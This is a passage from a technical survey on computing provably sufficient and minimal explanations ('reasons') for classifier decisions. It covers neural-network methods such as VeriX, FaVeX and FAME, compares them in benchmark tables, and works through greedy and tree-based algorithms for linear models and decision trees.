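*On Guaranteed Optimal Robust Explanations for NLP Models* (La Malfa, Zbrzezny and colleagues, 2021) computes minimum reasons for networks that classify film reviews and tweets as positive or negative. Each feature is a whole word, which the network receives as a vector of five numbers. A free word can take any vector in a region around its own, either a ball of radius ε or the smallest box that contains the vectors of its k nearest words. The texts had between 10 and 100 words, and the networks had up to six layers and 20,000 parameters. Treating words as features keeps the search manageable, since an input of 500 numbers has only 100 features.

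The plain hitting-set algorithm often failed to finish on these networks, so La Malfa and colleagues added a search for small difference sets. After each failed proposal, the program picks a few words at random, shifts their vectors in the direction given by the network's gradient, and checks whether the predicted class changes. It then tries again with fewer words. For two texts, this cut the time from 88 and 115 seconds to 9 and 10 seconds. For three others, the plain algorithm had not finished after two hours, while the improved version took 79, 159 and 1,521 seconds.

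Their second method looks for the largest set of words that can be freed together, since the remaining words then form a minimum reason. It picks a word and explores two branches, one with the word free and one with it fixed. By monotonicity, if a group of words cannot be freed together, neither can any group that contains it, so the search skips those groups. It also abandons a branch if freeing every remaining candidate would not give a larger set than the best found so far.

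On the three-feature network with the input (1,1,1), suppose this search starts with feature 2. It can free features 2 and 3 together because {1} is sufficient, but it cannot also free feature 1. The other branch, where feature 2 is fixed, could free at most features 1 and 3, which is no more than the two already freed, so the search ends with {1}. If the search stops early, the features outside the best free set found so far still form a sufficient reason, whereas a hitting-set search that stops early gives only a lower bound on the size of a minimum reason.

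Neither method was always faster. On one nine-word review, the second method took 0.44 seconds and the improved hitting-set algorithm took 10, but on one tweet they took 931 and 159 seconds. Both slowed down sharply as the allowed changes grew. When ε rose from 0.01 to 0.1, the average time rose from 8 to 2,540 seconds for the second method and from 64 to 3,563 seconds for hitting sets, while the average reason grew only from 5 to 7.5 words. For one ten-word review, the minimum reason at ε = 0.1 was the whole review, so an exact search over a large region can take a long time without narrowing down which words matter.

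### Certified bounds from both sides

In *Towards Formal XAI*, Bassan and Katz (2022) settle for a subset-minimal reason but also bound how much larger than the minimum it can be. One of the two processes their program runs in parallel is the deletion algorithm, which tries to drop features in order of increasing importance, as ranked by LIME. The remaining features are always a sufficient reason, so their number is an upper bound on the minimum size.

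The other process computes a lower bound from difference sets that contain only one or two features. It first looks for necessary features, the ones that every sufficient reason contains because changing them alone can change the class. The process then tests every pair of the remaining features, and every sufficient reason must contain at least one feature from each pair that can change the class. If the features are the vertices of a graph and these pairs are its edges, the features that a reason contains from the pairs form a vertex cover. Hence

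(number of necessary features) + (size of a minimum vertex cover of the pairs) ≤ size of a minimum reason.

For the input (1,1,1), the three-feature network has no necessary features, but altering the pair {1,2} or the pair {1,3} can change the output. Feature 1 is in both pairs, so the bound is 1, which is the size of the minimum reason.

An image with 784 pixels has 784 single features and up to 306,936 pairs to test. Each test leaves only one or two features free, so it is usually much faster than checking a small candidate reason, which leaves almost every feature free. Testing sets of three would take up to 80 million tests, the same number as in the brute-force search.

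Bassan and Katz approximate the minimum vertex cover with a greedy method. It picks a pair that is not yet covered, adds both of its features to the cover and repeats until every pair is covered. The picked pairs share no features, and any cover needs at least one feature from each, so the number of picked pairs is a lower bound on the minimum cover size. The greedy cover has twice that many features, so it is at most twice the minimum size, but its size is not a valid lower bound. The certified ratios that Bassan and Katz report are therefore valid only if they used the number of picked pairs as the bound.

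The lower-bound process also saves work for the deletion algorithm, which need not test the necessary features. When the algorithm drops one feature of a pair, it must keep the other. Bassan and Katz add a shortcut for failed checks. They hold the features already dropped at their values in the counterexample and test the remaining features one at a time, letting only that feature vary. Any feature that can produce a different class in this way must stay.

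Their networks had two hidden layers of 30 and 10 units and classified images of handwritten digits (the MNIST dataset) or clothing (Fashion-MNIST). For each dataset, they explained the 100 images on which the network was least confident, with a limit of one hour per image. The ratio of the upper bound to the lower bound averaged 1.61 on the digits, so the reasons were on average at most about 60% larger than the minimum. On the clothing images, the ratio averaged about 1.2. All the clothing runs finished, in 141 seconds on average, but only 16% of the digit runs did. The unfinished runs still returned sufficient reasons, but these may have included unnecessary features.

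Choosing images with low confidence probably made the lower bound tighter. When the top two classes have nearly equal scores, changing a single pixel is more likely to reverse their order. For a confident decision, few single features or pairs may be able to change the class, so the bound can be far below the minimum. In the network with 1,010 features, an input must differ from the all-ones input in at least 502 places to change the output. The lower bound is therefore zero, although the minimum reason has ten features and the deletion algorithm usually returns 500.

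Bassan and Katz also grouped neighbouring pixels into patches and searched for a small set of patches. All the digit runs then finished, in 115 seconds on average instead of nearly an hour. The ratio was 1.49 relative to the minimum set of patches and 5.13 relative to the minimum set of pixels. The second ratio is higher partly because the patches include pixels that the guarantee does not need, and partly because the lower bound counts only one pixel for each patch that every reason must touch.

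A ratio like 1.61 describes a particular set of runs. The earlier results on approximation show that no efficient algorithm can guarantee such a ratio for all allowed inputs. Bassan and colleagues show that, even when a reason only has to preserve the output with high probability, no efficient algorithm can guarantee a bounded approximation for a reason that explains a single decision. They also study "global" reasons, which are sets of features that preserve the output with high probability on average over all inputs. When the probabilities come from a fixed dataset, an efficient algorithm can find a global reason within a constant factor of the minimum size, even for a neural network.

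### Bounds that meet

Refaeli, Elboher and colleagues (2026), in *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?*, close the gap between the two bounds for networks that add up separate scores for small, non-overlapping groups of features. Each choice of which features to free in a group has a worst-case loss, which is the furthest the group's score can then fall towards the opposite decision. Because the groups share no features, these losses can all happen at once, so a set of fixed features is sufficient exactly when the losses from all the groups add up to no more than the margin of the original decision.

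The three-feature network has this form, with the groups {1} and {2,3}. For the input (1,1,1), its final sum is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1, so the margin is 1. With 0/1 features, freeing feature 1 can lower the sum by 1, and so can freeing feature 2, feature 3 or both. The margin therefore allows freeing either feature 1 or the whole second group, but not both. Freeing the second group leaves fewer fixed features, so the minimum reason is {1}. For larger networks, solving a mixed-integer program determines which features to free.

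When the features are real numbers, computing the losses exactly is too expensive, so a verifier computes a lower and an upper estimate of each one. The program then solves the problem twice:

- With the upper estimates, it finds a set that is certainly sufficient, so the size of this set is an upper bound on the minimum.
- With the lower estimates, it may find a set that is not sufficient, but no sufficient reason can be smaller than this set.

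If the two sizes are equal, the first set is a minimum reason. Otherwise, the verifier narrows the estimates and the program solves both problems again. The method needs an estimate for every subset of every group, which is 16 for a group of four features and 64 for a group of six. On bicycle rental data, it solved every instance with groups of up to four or five features but had much more difficulty with groups of six.

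These results also help show whether a minimum reason is worth the extra computation. Refaeli and colleagues compared their method with the deletion algorithm on nine datasets, for changes of at most 0.1. On the COMPAS data, which concern criminal defendants, minimum reasons contained 19.7% of the features on average. The deletion algorithm's reasons contained 31.5% when it took the features in a fixed order and 23.7% in order of sensitivity. On the California Housing data, sensitivity ordering gave 15.8% against a minimum of 15.7%, and it took 10 seconds instead of 50. The gap was widest on the HELOC data, which concern home-equity credit. Minimum reasons there contained 21.1% of the features, compared with 55.2% for deletion in the fixed order and 62.3% in order of sensitivity. The deletion runs averaged about 50 minutes or more, so timeouts may account for some of the difference.

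The extra computation that Ignatiev and colleagues questioned can therefore be worthwhile for only some decisions, and a good order for the deletion algorithm removes much of the difference. On COMPAS and HELOC, the exact method was also faster than deletion, but only because these networks keep their groups small and separate. For networks without that structure, recent methods mostly look for subset-minimal reasons. Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2025) do this in *Explaining, Fast and Slow* by checking sets on a smaller network that stands in for the original.

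## Computing reasons for trained networks

A search for a minimum reason does not finish on most trained networks, so researchers aim for a subset-minimal one. They let each free feature change by at most a radius ε and run the deletion algorithm, using a verifier for each sufficiency check. *VeriX* (Wu, Wu and Barrett, 2022) applied this procedure to image classifiers, and later methods keep its outline. The user must choose ε, the order in which to try dropping features, whether to test them singly or in groups, and a verifier with a time limit. The radius determines what the guarantee covers, while the other choices affect the size of the reason and the time needed to find it.

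### The radius

A larger ε gives a stronger guarantee but usually a larger reason. For one handwritten 0, Wu, Wu and Barrett ran VeriX at several radii, starting with ε = 1, where a free pixel can turn from black to white. As they reduced ε to 0.1 and then 0.05, VeriX dropped more pixels from the reason. At ε = 0.01 it dropped all of them, so the empty set was a sufficient reason and explained nothing. They say that choosing a suitable radius is non-trivial and suggest showing the user how the reason changes with ε.

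The size of a reason also depends on how robust the network is. Wu and colleagues, whose later system is called VeriX+, compared two networks that classify MNIST digits, one of them trained to resist adversarial examples. At ε = 0.05, reasons for correctly classified images averaged 128 pixels for the adversarially trained network and 177 for the ordinary one. The empty set was sufficient for 52% of the adversarially trained network's images but only 4% of the ordinary network's. Misclassified images had much larger reasons, averaging 399 pixels for the ordinary network. Wu and colleagues therefore propose treating a large reason as a warning that the prediction may be wrong. A simple classifier given only the reason's size and the network's confidence distinguished correct from incorrect predictions 82% of the time on MNIST and 73% on GTSRB, a set of German traffic signs.

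The procedure also works for networks that output a number, if a reason only has to guarantee that the number changes by at most a chosen amount. Wu, Wu and Barrett computed reasons for a network that estimates an aircraft's distance from the centre of a taxiway from a 27 by 54 pixel camera image. The reasons contained the painted lines and, in some images, a region of bare tarmac at the bottom, where a line would have changed the estimate.

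### The order of features

The deletion algorithm is more likely to drop the features it tries early, so it should try the least important ones first. VeriX estimates importance by changing one pixel at a time, either setting it to zero or inverting its brightness, and measuring how far the network's confidence falls. It tries the pixels in order from the smallest effect to the largest. On MNIST digits, with ε = 0.05, this order gave reasons of 181 pixels on average, while random orders gave 294. On traffic signs, with ε = 0.005, the difference was smaller, 357 pixels against 384.

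This estimate measures the effect of a drastic change, but the guarantee covers only changes up to ε. VeriX+ instead varies one pixel at a time within ε, computes a lower bound on the predicted class's score over that range, and tries the pixels with the highest bounds first. For a convolutional network (one whose units each read a small patch of the image) trained on traffic signs, the average size of a reason fell from 569 to 356 of the 1,024 pixels.

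However, a change that lowers the predicted class's score may lower the other classes' scores just as much, leaving the decision unchanged. FaVeX, the system that De Palma and colleagues built, therefore ranks each pixel by a lower bound on the margin between the predicted class's score and the highest other score. They compared the orders on the same networks. For a traffic-sign network with 100 hidden units, the VeriX order gave reasons of 852 pixels, the VeriX+ order 290 and the FaVeX order 287. On the MNIST network of the same size, the VeriX+ order gave the smallest reasons, 77 pixels, and the two versions of the FaVeX order gave 83 and 102. No order was best on every network, as expected, since no efficient rule can guarantee a reason close to the minimum.

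### Testing features in groups

Deleting features one at a time takes one check per feature, so it is slow on large images even when each check is easy. *Space Explanations of Neural Network Classification* (2025) shows this with MNIST images resized to between 10 by 10 and 50 by 50 pixels. The run time of VeriX, which deletes features one at a time, grew faster with image size than that of the paper's own method, which makes a single verifier query and returns a different kind of explanation.

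Binary search reduces the number of checks when it can remove long runs of features at once. With the same feature order, it cut the average time for a convolutional MNIST network from 399 to 46 seconds, and the reasons were still 106 pixels. On the traffic-sign network with the VeriX order, Wu and colleagues' version of QuickXplain found reasons of 506 pixels, compared with 569 for binary search. With the better VeriX+ order, the sizes were almost equal, at 355 and 356 pixels, and QuickXplain took 330 seconds instead of 251.

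Grouping helps less when the reason is large. On networks with tens of thousands of hidden units or more, De Palma and colleagues found that binary search was usually slower than one-at-a-time deletion. FaVeX therefore starts with binary search, giving each group check a tenth of the normal time limit, and switches to testing the remaining features one at a time when a check of a single feature first fails. Since the order puts the easiest features first, long runs of droppable features are unlikely after that point.

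### Bounds before exact solving

A verifier that only computes bounds, without splitting into cases, is faster but leaves more checks undecided. Wu, Wu and Barrett ran VeriX with both kinds of verifier. On MNIST, the bounds-only verifier took 106 seconds per image instead of 175, but the average reason had 331 pixels instead of 181. All the reasons were sufficient, but the larger ones included pixels that could have been left out, because the bounds were too loose to show this. On traffic signs, where ε was ten times smaller, the average reason had 385 pixels with the bounds-only verifier and 357 with the other, and the times were almost the same.

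One can also use bounds first and call an exact solver only where they fail. Gomes, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), in *Bound Propagation meets Constraint Simplification*, do this for the mixed-integer method of Ignatiev and colleagues, in which free features range over their whole domain instead of a ball. They propagate intervals through the network, as in this example with two hidden units:

h1 = relu(x1 + x2)

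h2 = relu(x1 − x2)

score of class A = h1 + h2, score of class B = h1 − h2

Here x1 lies between 0 and 0.7 and x2 between 0.2 and 0.5. The network assigns the input (0.7, 0.2) to class A, with scores of 1.4 for A and 0.4 for B. To test whether feature 2 can be left out of the reason, we fix x1 at 0.7 and let x2 vary. Then h1 is between 0.9 and 1.2 and h2 between 0.2 and 0.5, so A's score is at least 1.1 and B's is at most 1.0. A's score is always higher, so feature 2 can be left out without calling the solver.

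To test feature 1 from the original input, we fix x2 = 0.2 and let x1 vary. A's score is then between 0.2 and 1.4, and B's is between −0.3 and 0.9. These intervals overlap, so they don't settle the test and the solver is needed. It finds that the scores tie whenever x1 is at most 0.2, so feature 1 stays in the reason.

Even when the intervals don't settle a check, they shorten the solver's work. A hidden unit whose sum cannot cross zero needs no on/off switch, and tighter limits on the other units leave the solver less to search. Gomes and colleagues compared their version with the original on networks of 3 to 16 units per layer. For 180 images of 64 pixels and a network with six layers of 12 units, the total time fell from 3,505 to 376 seconds. For 20 MNIST images and six layers of eight units, it fell from 9,171 to 2,513 seconds. On the smallest networks, the extra steps took more time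 than they saved, and the total for one MNIST network rose from 1,456 to 2,444 seconds.

Splitting the range of a feature can also remove switches. Consider a unit relu(2x2 − x1) with x1 between 0.2 and 0.7 and x2 between 0.2 and 0.5. Its sum lies between −0.3 and 0.8, so it may be active or inactive. In the upper half of x2's range, where x2 is at least 0.35, the sum is never negative and the unit is linear. In *Slice and Explain*, Queiroz, Cavalcante and Rocha (2026) halve the ranges of up to three features, which gives at most eight smaller problems. A set is sufficient exactly when none of these problems has a counterexample, so the check can stop at the first one found.

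Splitting saved time only on some networks and datasets. On networks with four layers of 16 units, three splits reduced the total time from 3,318 to 1,974 seconds on a heart-disease dataset and from 6,156 to 3,867 seconds on a credit dataset. On a dataset about cars, where splitting removed no switches, the time rose from 387 to 460 seconds. Splitting never helped on two-layer networks. Queiroz and colleagues randomly chose which features to split, and a better choice might help more often.

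### Explaining a smaller network first

In *Explaining, Fast and Slow*, Bassan and colleagues speed up each check by replacing the network with a smaller one. They merge hidden units that behave alike over the region being checked. For each class, the smaller network outputs a range that is guaranteed to contain the original network's score. If the range for the originally predicted class lies above all the others, the set is sufficient for the original network too. If the ranges overlap, the check is inconclusive, because the overlap may come from the merging.

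A toy example from the paper, with the merging simplified, has three features between 0 and 1, three hidden units and two classes:

score of class A = 2h1 + h2 + h3

score of class B = h1 + h2 + 5h3 + 10

The input (0,1,1) gets class B. If only feature 3 is fixed, h1 and h2 stay between 1 and 5, and h3 stays between 5 and 7. Merging all three hidden units into one gives a unit with a value between 1 and 7. A's score is then between 4 and 28 and B's between 17 and 59. These ranges overlap, so the check is undecided. If only h1 and h2 are merged, A's score is between 8 and 22 and B's is between 37 and 55, so B's score is always higher. Feature 3 alone is therefore a sufficient reason, and a network with two hidden units is enough to prove it.

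The full algorithm goes through the features in order and does the following for each one:

1. Build a reduced network and check whether the reason is still sufficient without the feature.
2. If it is, drop the feature.
3. If not, take the counterexample and run the original network on it. If the original also changes its decision, keep the feature.
4. Otherwise, split some of the merged units apart and return to the check with the slightly larger network.

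For the next feature, the algorithm starts from the network size that last worked. Given enough time, it returns the same reason as ordinary deletion that tests features in the same order, because the reduced network can grow back to the original. On MNIST it took 122 seconds per image instead of 208, on CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs of ten kinds of object) 1,181 instead of 1,838, and on traffic signs 10,235 instead of 23,504.

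The saving matters most when a run must stop early. With a budget of 100 seconds per MNIST image, Bassan and colleagues' method reduced the reason to 204 pixels on average, while ordinary deletion reached only 409. Stopping at a coarse network gives larger reasons. A network with only 10% of the original's units gave MNIST reasons of 507 pixels.

*Neuron Activation-based Computation of Logical Explanations for Deep Neural Networks* (2026) uses another approach for deeper networks. It analyzes a network layer by layer, looking for relationships among the units of each layer, instead of giving a solver one formula for the whole network.

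### Freeing many features from one set of bounds

All the methods so far depend on the order in which they consider features, but choosing a good order requires knowing which features matter, which is what the explanation is supposed to reveal. *FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) avoids this circularity by deciding about many features together. Checking each feature separately would not be enough. In the three-feature network that computes "x1 or (x2 and x3)", with the input (1,1,1), either feature 1 or feature 2 can be freed alone, but freeing both allows the counterexample (0,0,1).

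FAME uses a verifier's internal bounds instead of its yes/no answer. Refaeli and colleagues note that verifiers in the CROWN family, which includes the current state of the art, compute provable bounds on every unit and let other programs extract them. For each rival class, such a verifier gives a linear upper bound on the rival's lead over the predicted class. The lead is normally negative, and each free feature can raise the bound by at most a fixed amount. A set of features is safe to free if, for every rival, the bound at x plus the maximum increases from those features is at most zero.

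With a single rival, adding features in order of how much they can raise the bound, smallest first, gives the largest safe set. If the bound at x is −1 and four features can raise it by 0.1, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.6, the first three can be added, since together they raise it by at most 0.9. With several rivals, finding the largest set is NP-hard, because a feature may raise the bound a little for one rival and a lot for another. In that case, FAME uses a greedy rule, which repeatedly adds the feature whose largest increase, relative to the margin left for each rival, is smallest. In a single round, the greedy reasons were on average fewer than ten pixels larger than those from an exact solver, and the greedy rule was at least nine times faster.

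The bounds are loose when every pixel can vary. FAME therefore computes them only for inputs that differ from x in at most m features. This is enough to justify freeing up to m features, because every completion then differs from x in at most m places. After each round, FAME recomputes the bounds, letting the freed features and m others vary, and stops when it can free nothing more. It then tests the remaining features one at a time with the same bounds.

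The result is always a sufficient reason, but a stronger verifier might shrink it. An optional last stage searches for adversarial examples to find features that cannot be dropped. By monotonicity, these features must stay no matter which others are freed, so the program can fix them all at once. VeriX+ then tests the remaining features with an exact verifier. The table gives average reason sizes in pixels and times in seconds, with ε = 0.05 for MNIST and 0.01 for traffic signs.

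| Network | VeriX+ alone | FAME | FAME, then exact stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | 280 in 14 s | 225 in 9 s | 224 in 14 s |
| MNIST, convolutional | 160 in 57 s | 122 in 6 s | 114 in 34 s |
| Traffic signs, fully connected | 313 in 56 s | 333 in 5 s | 333 in 9 s |
| Traffic signs, convolutional | 338 in 185 s | 322 in 7 s | 322 in 138 s |

On the fully connected traffic-sign network, the reasons were larger than those of VeriX+, although Boumazouza and colleagues describe the reductions in size as consistent. The speed-up is clearer, reaching 25 times on the convolutional traffic-sign network. The second row also gives evidence of the gap between subset-minimal and minimum reasons. Wu and colleagues had speculated that VeriX reasons on MNIST were already close to the minimum. In this row, the reasons from VeriX+ alone were on average about 40% larger than others that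 the same exact verifier accepted, so they were at least that far above the minimum.

### Reusing work between checks

Successive checks in a deletion run are nearly identical, since each usually frees just one more feature than the last successful check. De Palma and colleagues use this similarity in two ways.

First, FaVeX reuses case splits from earlier proofs. Suppose branch and bound ended one check with three cases: unit A is active; A is inactive and B is active; or both are inactive. FaVeX stores these cases and starts the next check from them instead of from the undivided problem. This is sound because the three cases cover every possibility, whichever features are free. If too many cases accumulate, FaVeX discards them and starts again from the undivided problem.

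The other reuses failed searches for counterexamples. Such a search still ends at some point z where the margin is small. For the next check, FaVeX holds the previously free features at their values in z and varies only the new feature. This search is much smaller, and it starts close to a change of decision. Bassan and Katz use a similar shortcut that starts from an earlier counterexample.

De Palma and colleagues first tested FaVeX on fully connected networks with two hidden layers of 10 or 50 units. They ran every method with the same verifier and feature order on the first 100 test images. The methods returned reasons of the same average size. The table gives the average time per image in seconds.

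| Dataset | Hidden units | ε | Pixels in reason | One at a time | Binary search | FaVeX |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 20 | 0.1 | 71 | 183 | 65 | 21 |
| Traffic signs | 20 | 0.05 | 352 | 518 | 345 | 26 |
| MNIST | 100 | 0.2 | 83 | 243 | 146 | 48 |
| Traffic signs | 100 | 0.1 | 287 | 688 | 477 | 30 |
| CIFAR-10 | 100 | 2/255 | 204 | 468 | 198 | 14 |

FaVeX was 13 to 16 times faster than binary search on traffic signs and CIFAR-10, but only about three times faster on MNIST. On the traffic-sign network with 100 hidden units, storing cases cut the time from 477 to 275 seconds. Narrowing the counterexample search then cut it to 55 seconds, and switching to one-at-a-time testing cut it to 30.

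Storing cases did not help on much larger networks. With so many units, a split that was useful in one check is unlikely to be useful in the next.

### What a time limit does to minimality

When a check times out, the algorithm keeps the feature in the reason without proof that it is needed. For example, if the first check times out on the three-feature network with input (1,1,1) and order 2, 3, 1, the algorithm keeps feature 2. It then drops feature 3, because {1,2} is sufficient, and keeps feature 1, because {2} fails on (0,1,0). It returns {1,2}, although {1} is sufficient.

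On large networks, this can happen to every feature in the reason. De Palma and colleagues ran the ordinary procedure, with a limit of 60 seconds per check, on a seven-layer convolutional network with about 230,000 ReLU units. Others had trained the network to be provably robust, which makes it easier to verify than an ordinary network of that size. For three MNIST images, with ε = 0.25, the average reason had 452 of the 784 pixels and took about four hours to compute. The verifier found no counterexample for any of those pixels. The reasons are proved sufficient, but on average they cover more than half the image, and any of their pixels might be unnecessary.

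One cause is that the ordinary algorithm holds undecided features fixed. Each check then covers a region only slightly larger than one the verifier has already proved safe, where counterexamples may be rare or absent. De Palma and colleagues change this by leaving undecided features free in later checks. Their "verifier-optimal" explanation sorts the features into three groups:

- Excluded features can all vary together, and the verifier has proved that the decision holds.
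- Undecided features are those on which the verifier reached no answer.
- Confirmed features each have a counterexample in which that feature varies along with the excluded and undecided ones.

The reported reason consists of the confirmed and undecided features. The table compares it with the ordinary reason on two networks trained for provable robustness. The figures are averages over ten images for the smaller network and three for the larger.

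| Dataset and ε | ReLU units | Method | Pixels kept | Confirmed | Undecided | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.25 | 25,000 | ordinary | 248 | 0 | 248 | 45 |
| MNIST, 0.25 | 25,000 | verifier-optimal | 255 | 160 | 94 | 10 |
| MNIST, 0.25 | 230,000 | ordinary | 452 | 0 | 452 | 239 |
| MNIST, 0.25 | 230,000 | verifier-optimal | 457 | 207 | 249 | 74 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 25,000 | ordinary | 461 | 0 | 461 | 150 |
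| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 25,000 | verifier-optimal | 462 | 210 | 252 | 19 |
| CIFAR-10, 16/255 | 230,000 | ordinary | 731 | 0 | 731 | 425 |
| CIFAR-10, 16/255 | 230,000 | verifier-optimal | 733 | 467 | 266 | 109 |

The verifier-optimal runs were faster because the verifier can stop as soon as it finds a counterexample, while an undecided check runs until its time limit. They also separate the pixels known to matter from those that may not. In one MNIST image, De Palma and colleagues found that the pixels known to matter suggested a recognisable change of one digit into another.

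A confirmed feature can still be redundant, however. Take the three-feature network again with the order 1, 2, 3, and suppose that the check of feature 1 times out, so feature 1 is left undecided and free. Freeing feature 2 as well allows the counterexample (0,0,1), and freeing feature 3 instead allows (0,1,0), so features 2 and 3 are both confirmed. The reported reason is {1,2,3}, although {1,2} and {1,3} are both sufficient. With the same timeout, the ordinary algorithm would have kept feature 1, dropped the other two and returned {1}.

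The counterexamples do show that if the confirmed features alone are a sufficient reason, they are a subset-minimal one, as {2,3} is here. The verifier could not determine within its time limit whether they are sufficient.

### Judging a reported reason

A report of a reason should state the allowed inputs, which for a ball means the value of ε and the scale of the features. An average also depends on which decisions it covers. Wu and colleagues leave out images for which the empty set is sufficient. This is sensible for measuring explanations, but it raises a robust network's average. An average over three images, as for the largest networks above, could change considerably with another three.

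Next, a reason's sufficiency must be proved, not just tested on samples. The Anchor heuristic, for example, tests only random completions. Wu, Wu and Barrett overlaid each of its explanations for 100 MNIST images on other images from the dataset. After ten tests, 85 of the explanations had held every time, but after 1,000 tests only 37 had. On traffic signs the number fell from 72 to 15. Bassan and colleagues checked Anchor's explanations with a verifier and found 25% of them sufficient on MNIST, 3% on CIFAR-10 and 17% on traffic signs. Another sampling method, SIS, did no better on any of the three. Anchor took about a second per image, so it can suggest a reason quickly, but usually without a guarantee of sufficiency.

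A claim that no feature in a reason is superfluous must be supported by the counterexamples that the deletion algorithm produces, one for each feature. These counterexamples can also show which other classes the features rule out. For a handwritten 1, VeriX showed which of the kept pixels ruled out an 8, a 5 or a 2, and many of them were black background pixels that would have formed part of the other digit. If a report gives no counterexamples, the next best evidence is the number of checks that timed out.

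"Minimal" and "optimal" have several meanings in this literature. Wu, Wu and Barrett call a subset-minimal reason "optimal", while La Malfa and colleagues use the same word for a minimum reason.

| Term | Where it appears | What it guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| optimal robust explanation | VeriX, VeriX+ | subset-minimal, if no check timed out |
| optimal robust explanation | La Malfa and colleagues | minimum |
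| abstract minimal explanation | FAME | sufficient, and the same bounds cannot clear any further feature |
| verifier-optimal robust explanation | FaVeX | sufficient, with a counterexample for each confirmed feature only when the undecided features may vary too |
| cardinality-minimal explanation | Ignatiev and colleagues | minimum |

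## Decision trees and linear models

Computing a reason for a trained network is slow mainly because every sufficiency check is a hard problem. For a linear model or a decision tree, a check takes time proportional to the model's size, so the deletion algorithm needs no verifier and finds a subset-minimal reason quickly. Finding a minimum reason is also easy for a linear model but NP-hard for a decision tree. Unless stated otherwise, the features in this section are 0 or 1 and every 0/1 vector is an allowed input.

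### Linear models

A linear model (or perceptron) is an MLP with no hidden layer. It outputs 1 when its score w1x1 + … + wnxn + b is at least 0. Suppose the output on x is 1. A set S is sufficient if the completion with the lowest score still scores at least 0. That completion is easy to find because each free feature contributes to the score independently, so free features with positive weights are set to 0 and those with negative weights to 1. If the output on x is 0, S is sufficient if the highest score of any completion is below 0.

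A linear model with weights w = (5, −2, 2, −2, 1) and bias b = −1 gives the input x = (1,0,1,0,1) a score of 5 + 2 + 1 − 1 = 7. With no feature fixed, the worst completion is (0,1,0,1,0), which scores −5. A feature's gain is how much fixing it at its value in x raises this worst-case score.

| Feature | Weight | Value in x | Term at x | Lowest possible term | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 1 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
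| 2 | −2 | 0 | 0 | −2 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 4 | −2 | 0 | 0 | −2 | 2 |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

A set is sufficient exactly when its gains add up to at least 5, which raises the worst-case score from −5 to at least 0. The greedy algorithm adds features in order of decreasing gain until the set is sufficient. Here it stops after feature 1, so {1} is a minimum reason. The set {2,3,5} has a total gain of 5, and dropping any feature leaves at most 4, so it is subset-minimal but not minimum. The same is true of any three of the features 2 to 5.

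### Why the greedy set is a minimum

Barceló and colleagues use an exchange argument to prove that the greedy algorithm is correct. Suppose the algorithm stops after j features, and some sufficient reason has fewer than j. Adding features to that reason until it has exactly j − 1 gives a set R that is still sufficient. Let P be the first j − 1 features the algorithm took.

If R and P differ, then P contains a feature p that is not in R, and R contains a feature r that is not in P. The algorithm chose p over r, so the gain of p is at least the gain of r, and replacing r with p in R does not lower the total. Repeating this exchange turns R into P without lowering the total, so P is also sufficient. The algorithm would then have stopped after j − 1 features, a contradiction.

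The slowest step is sorting the gains. Marques-Silva, Gerspacher and colleagues (2020), in *Explaining Naive Bayes and Other Linear Classifiers with Polynomial Time and Delay*, give the same algorithm and point out that the task resembles the knapsack problem, which is NP-hard. In the relevant version, the goal is to find the set of items with the smallest total size whose values add up to more than a threshold. Finding a minimum reason avoids this hardness because every feature has the same size. If feature 1 in the example had size 4 and each of the others had size 1, the sufficient reason with the smallest total size would be {2,3,5}, or another set of three, and the greedy algorithm would miss it.

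The deletion algorithm also finds a minimum reason for a linear model if it tries features in order of increasing gain. In the example, it drops features 5, 4, 3 and 2, which lowers the total gain from 12 to 5, and then has to keep feature 1. In general, once it has to keep one feature, it has to keep all the later ones, because their gains are at least as large. It therefore returns the features with the largest gains, as the greedy algorithm does. For networks, the hard part was finding such an order.

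### Other kinds of linear classifier

The greedy algorithm works for any classifier that adds up one term per feature. A feature's gain is its term at x minus the lowest term it could contribute, whether the feature is categorical or numeric with known bounds. Marques-Silva and colleagues apply the algorithm to naive Bayes classifiers, which multiply one probability per feature. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum.

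One of their examples predicts whether a radio listener is young or old from whether the listener likes each of four stations. For someone who likes stations 1 and 3 but not 2 and 4, the classifier predicts "young" with a score of 2.56. The gains for stations 1 to 4 are 6.43, 5.90, 0 and 2.49. Station 3 has no gain because liking it already counts towards "old", so changing its value could not lower the score. The worst-case score with nothing fixed is −12.26, and the two largest gains add up to 12.33, so liking station 1 and not liking station 2 are together enough for the prediction. The earlier algorithms of Shih and colleagues for such classifiers needed exponential time and space in the worst case.

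A single decision can have very many reasons. For example, a linear model might have 20 features of weight 1 and output 1 when at least ten of them are 1. For the all-ones input, every set of ten features is a minimum reason, and there are 184,756 such sets. Marques-Silva and colleagues give an algorithm that lists all the subset-minimal reasons, with only a short computation between one and the next. It searches through choices of features and abandons a branch as soon as no reason can lie in it.

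### The check for decision trees

A decision tree starts at its root, tests one feature at each inner node, follows the branch for that feature's value, and ends at a leaf that gives the output. The function "x1 or (x2 and x3)", which the three-feature network computes, has this tree:

1. Test x2. If it is 0, test x1 and output its value.
2. If x2 is 1, test x3. If it is 0, test x1 and output its value.
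3. If x3 is also 1, output 1.

A set S is sufficient if, after deleting every branch that contradicts the fixed features, every leaf still reachable from the root gives the original output. For the input (1,1,1) and S = {1}, this removes the two branches for x1 = 0. Every remaining leaf outputs 1, so {1} is sufficient. For S = {2}, it removes only the branch for x2 = 0. The path x2 = 1, x3 = 0, x1 = 0 still leads to an output of 0, so (0,1,0) is a counterexample.

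The check is exact if no path tests the same feature twice, because some completion then follows each remaining path. If a path repeats a feature, one can simplify the tree first. The running time is linear in the number of edges, which is how Barceló and colleagues measure tree size. Their result also covers free binary decision diagrams, in which different branches may lead to the same node.

### Reading the difference sets off a tree

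The leaves also show why the minimum-reason question is in a lower complexity class for trees than for networks. Each leaf whose output differs from f(x) has a difference set, which contains the features on its path whose required values differ from their values in x. A completion of S can reach the leaf exactly when S contains none of these features. So S is a sufficient reason exactly when it contains at least one feature from every difference set.

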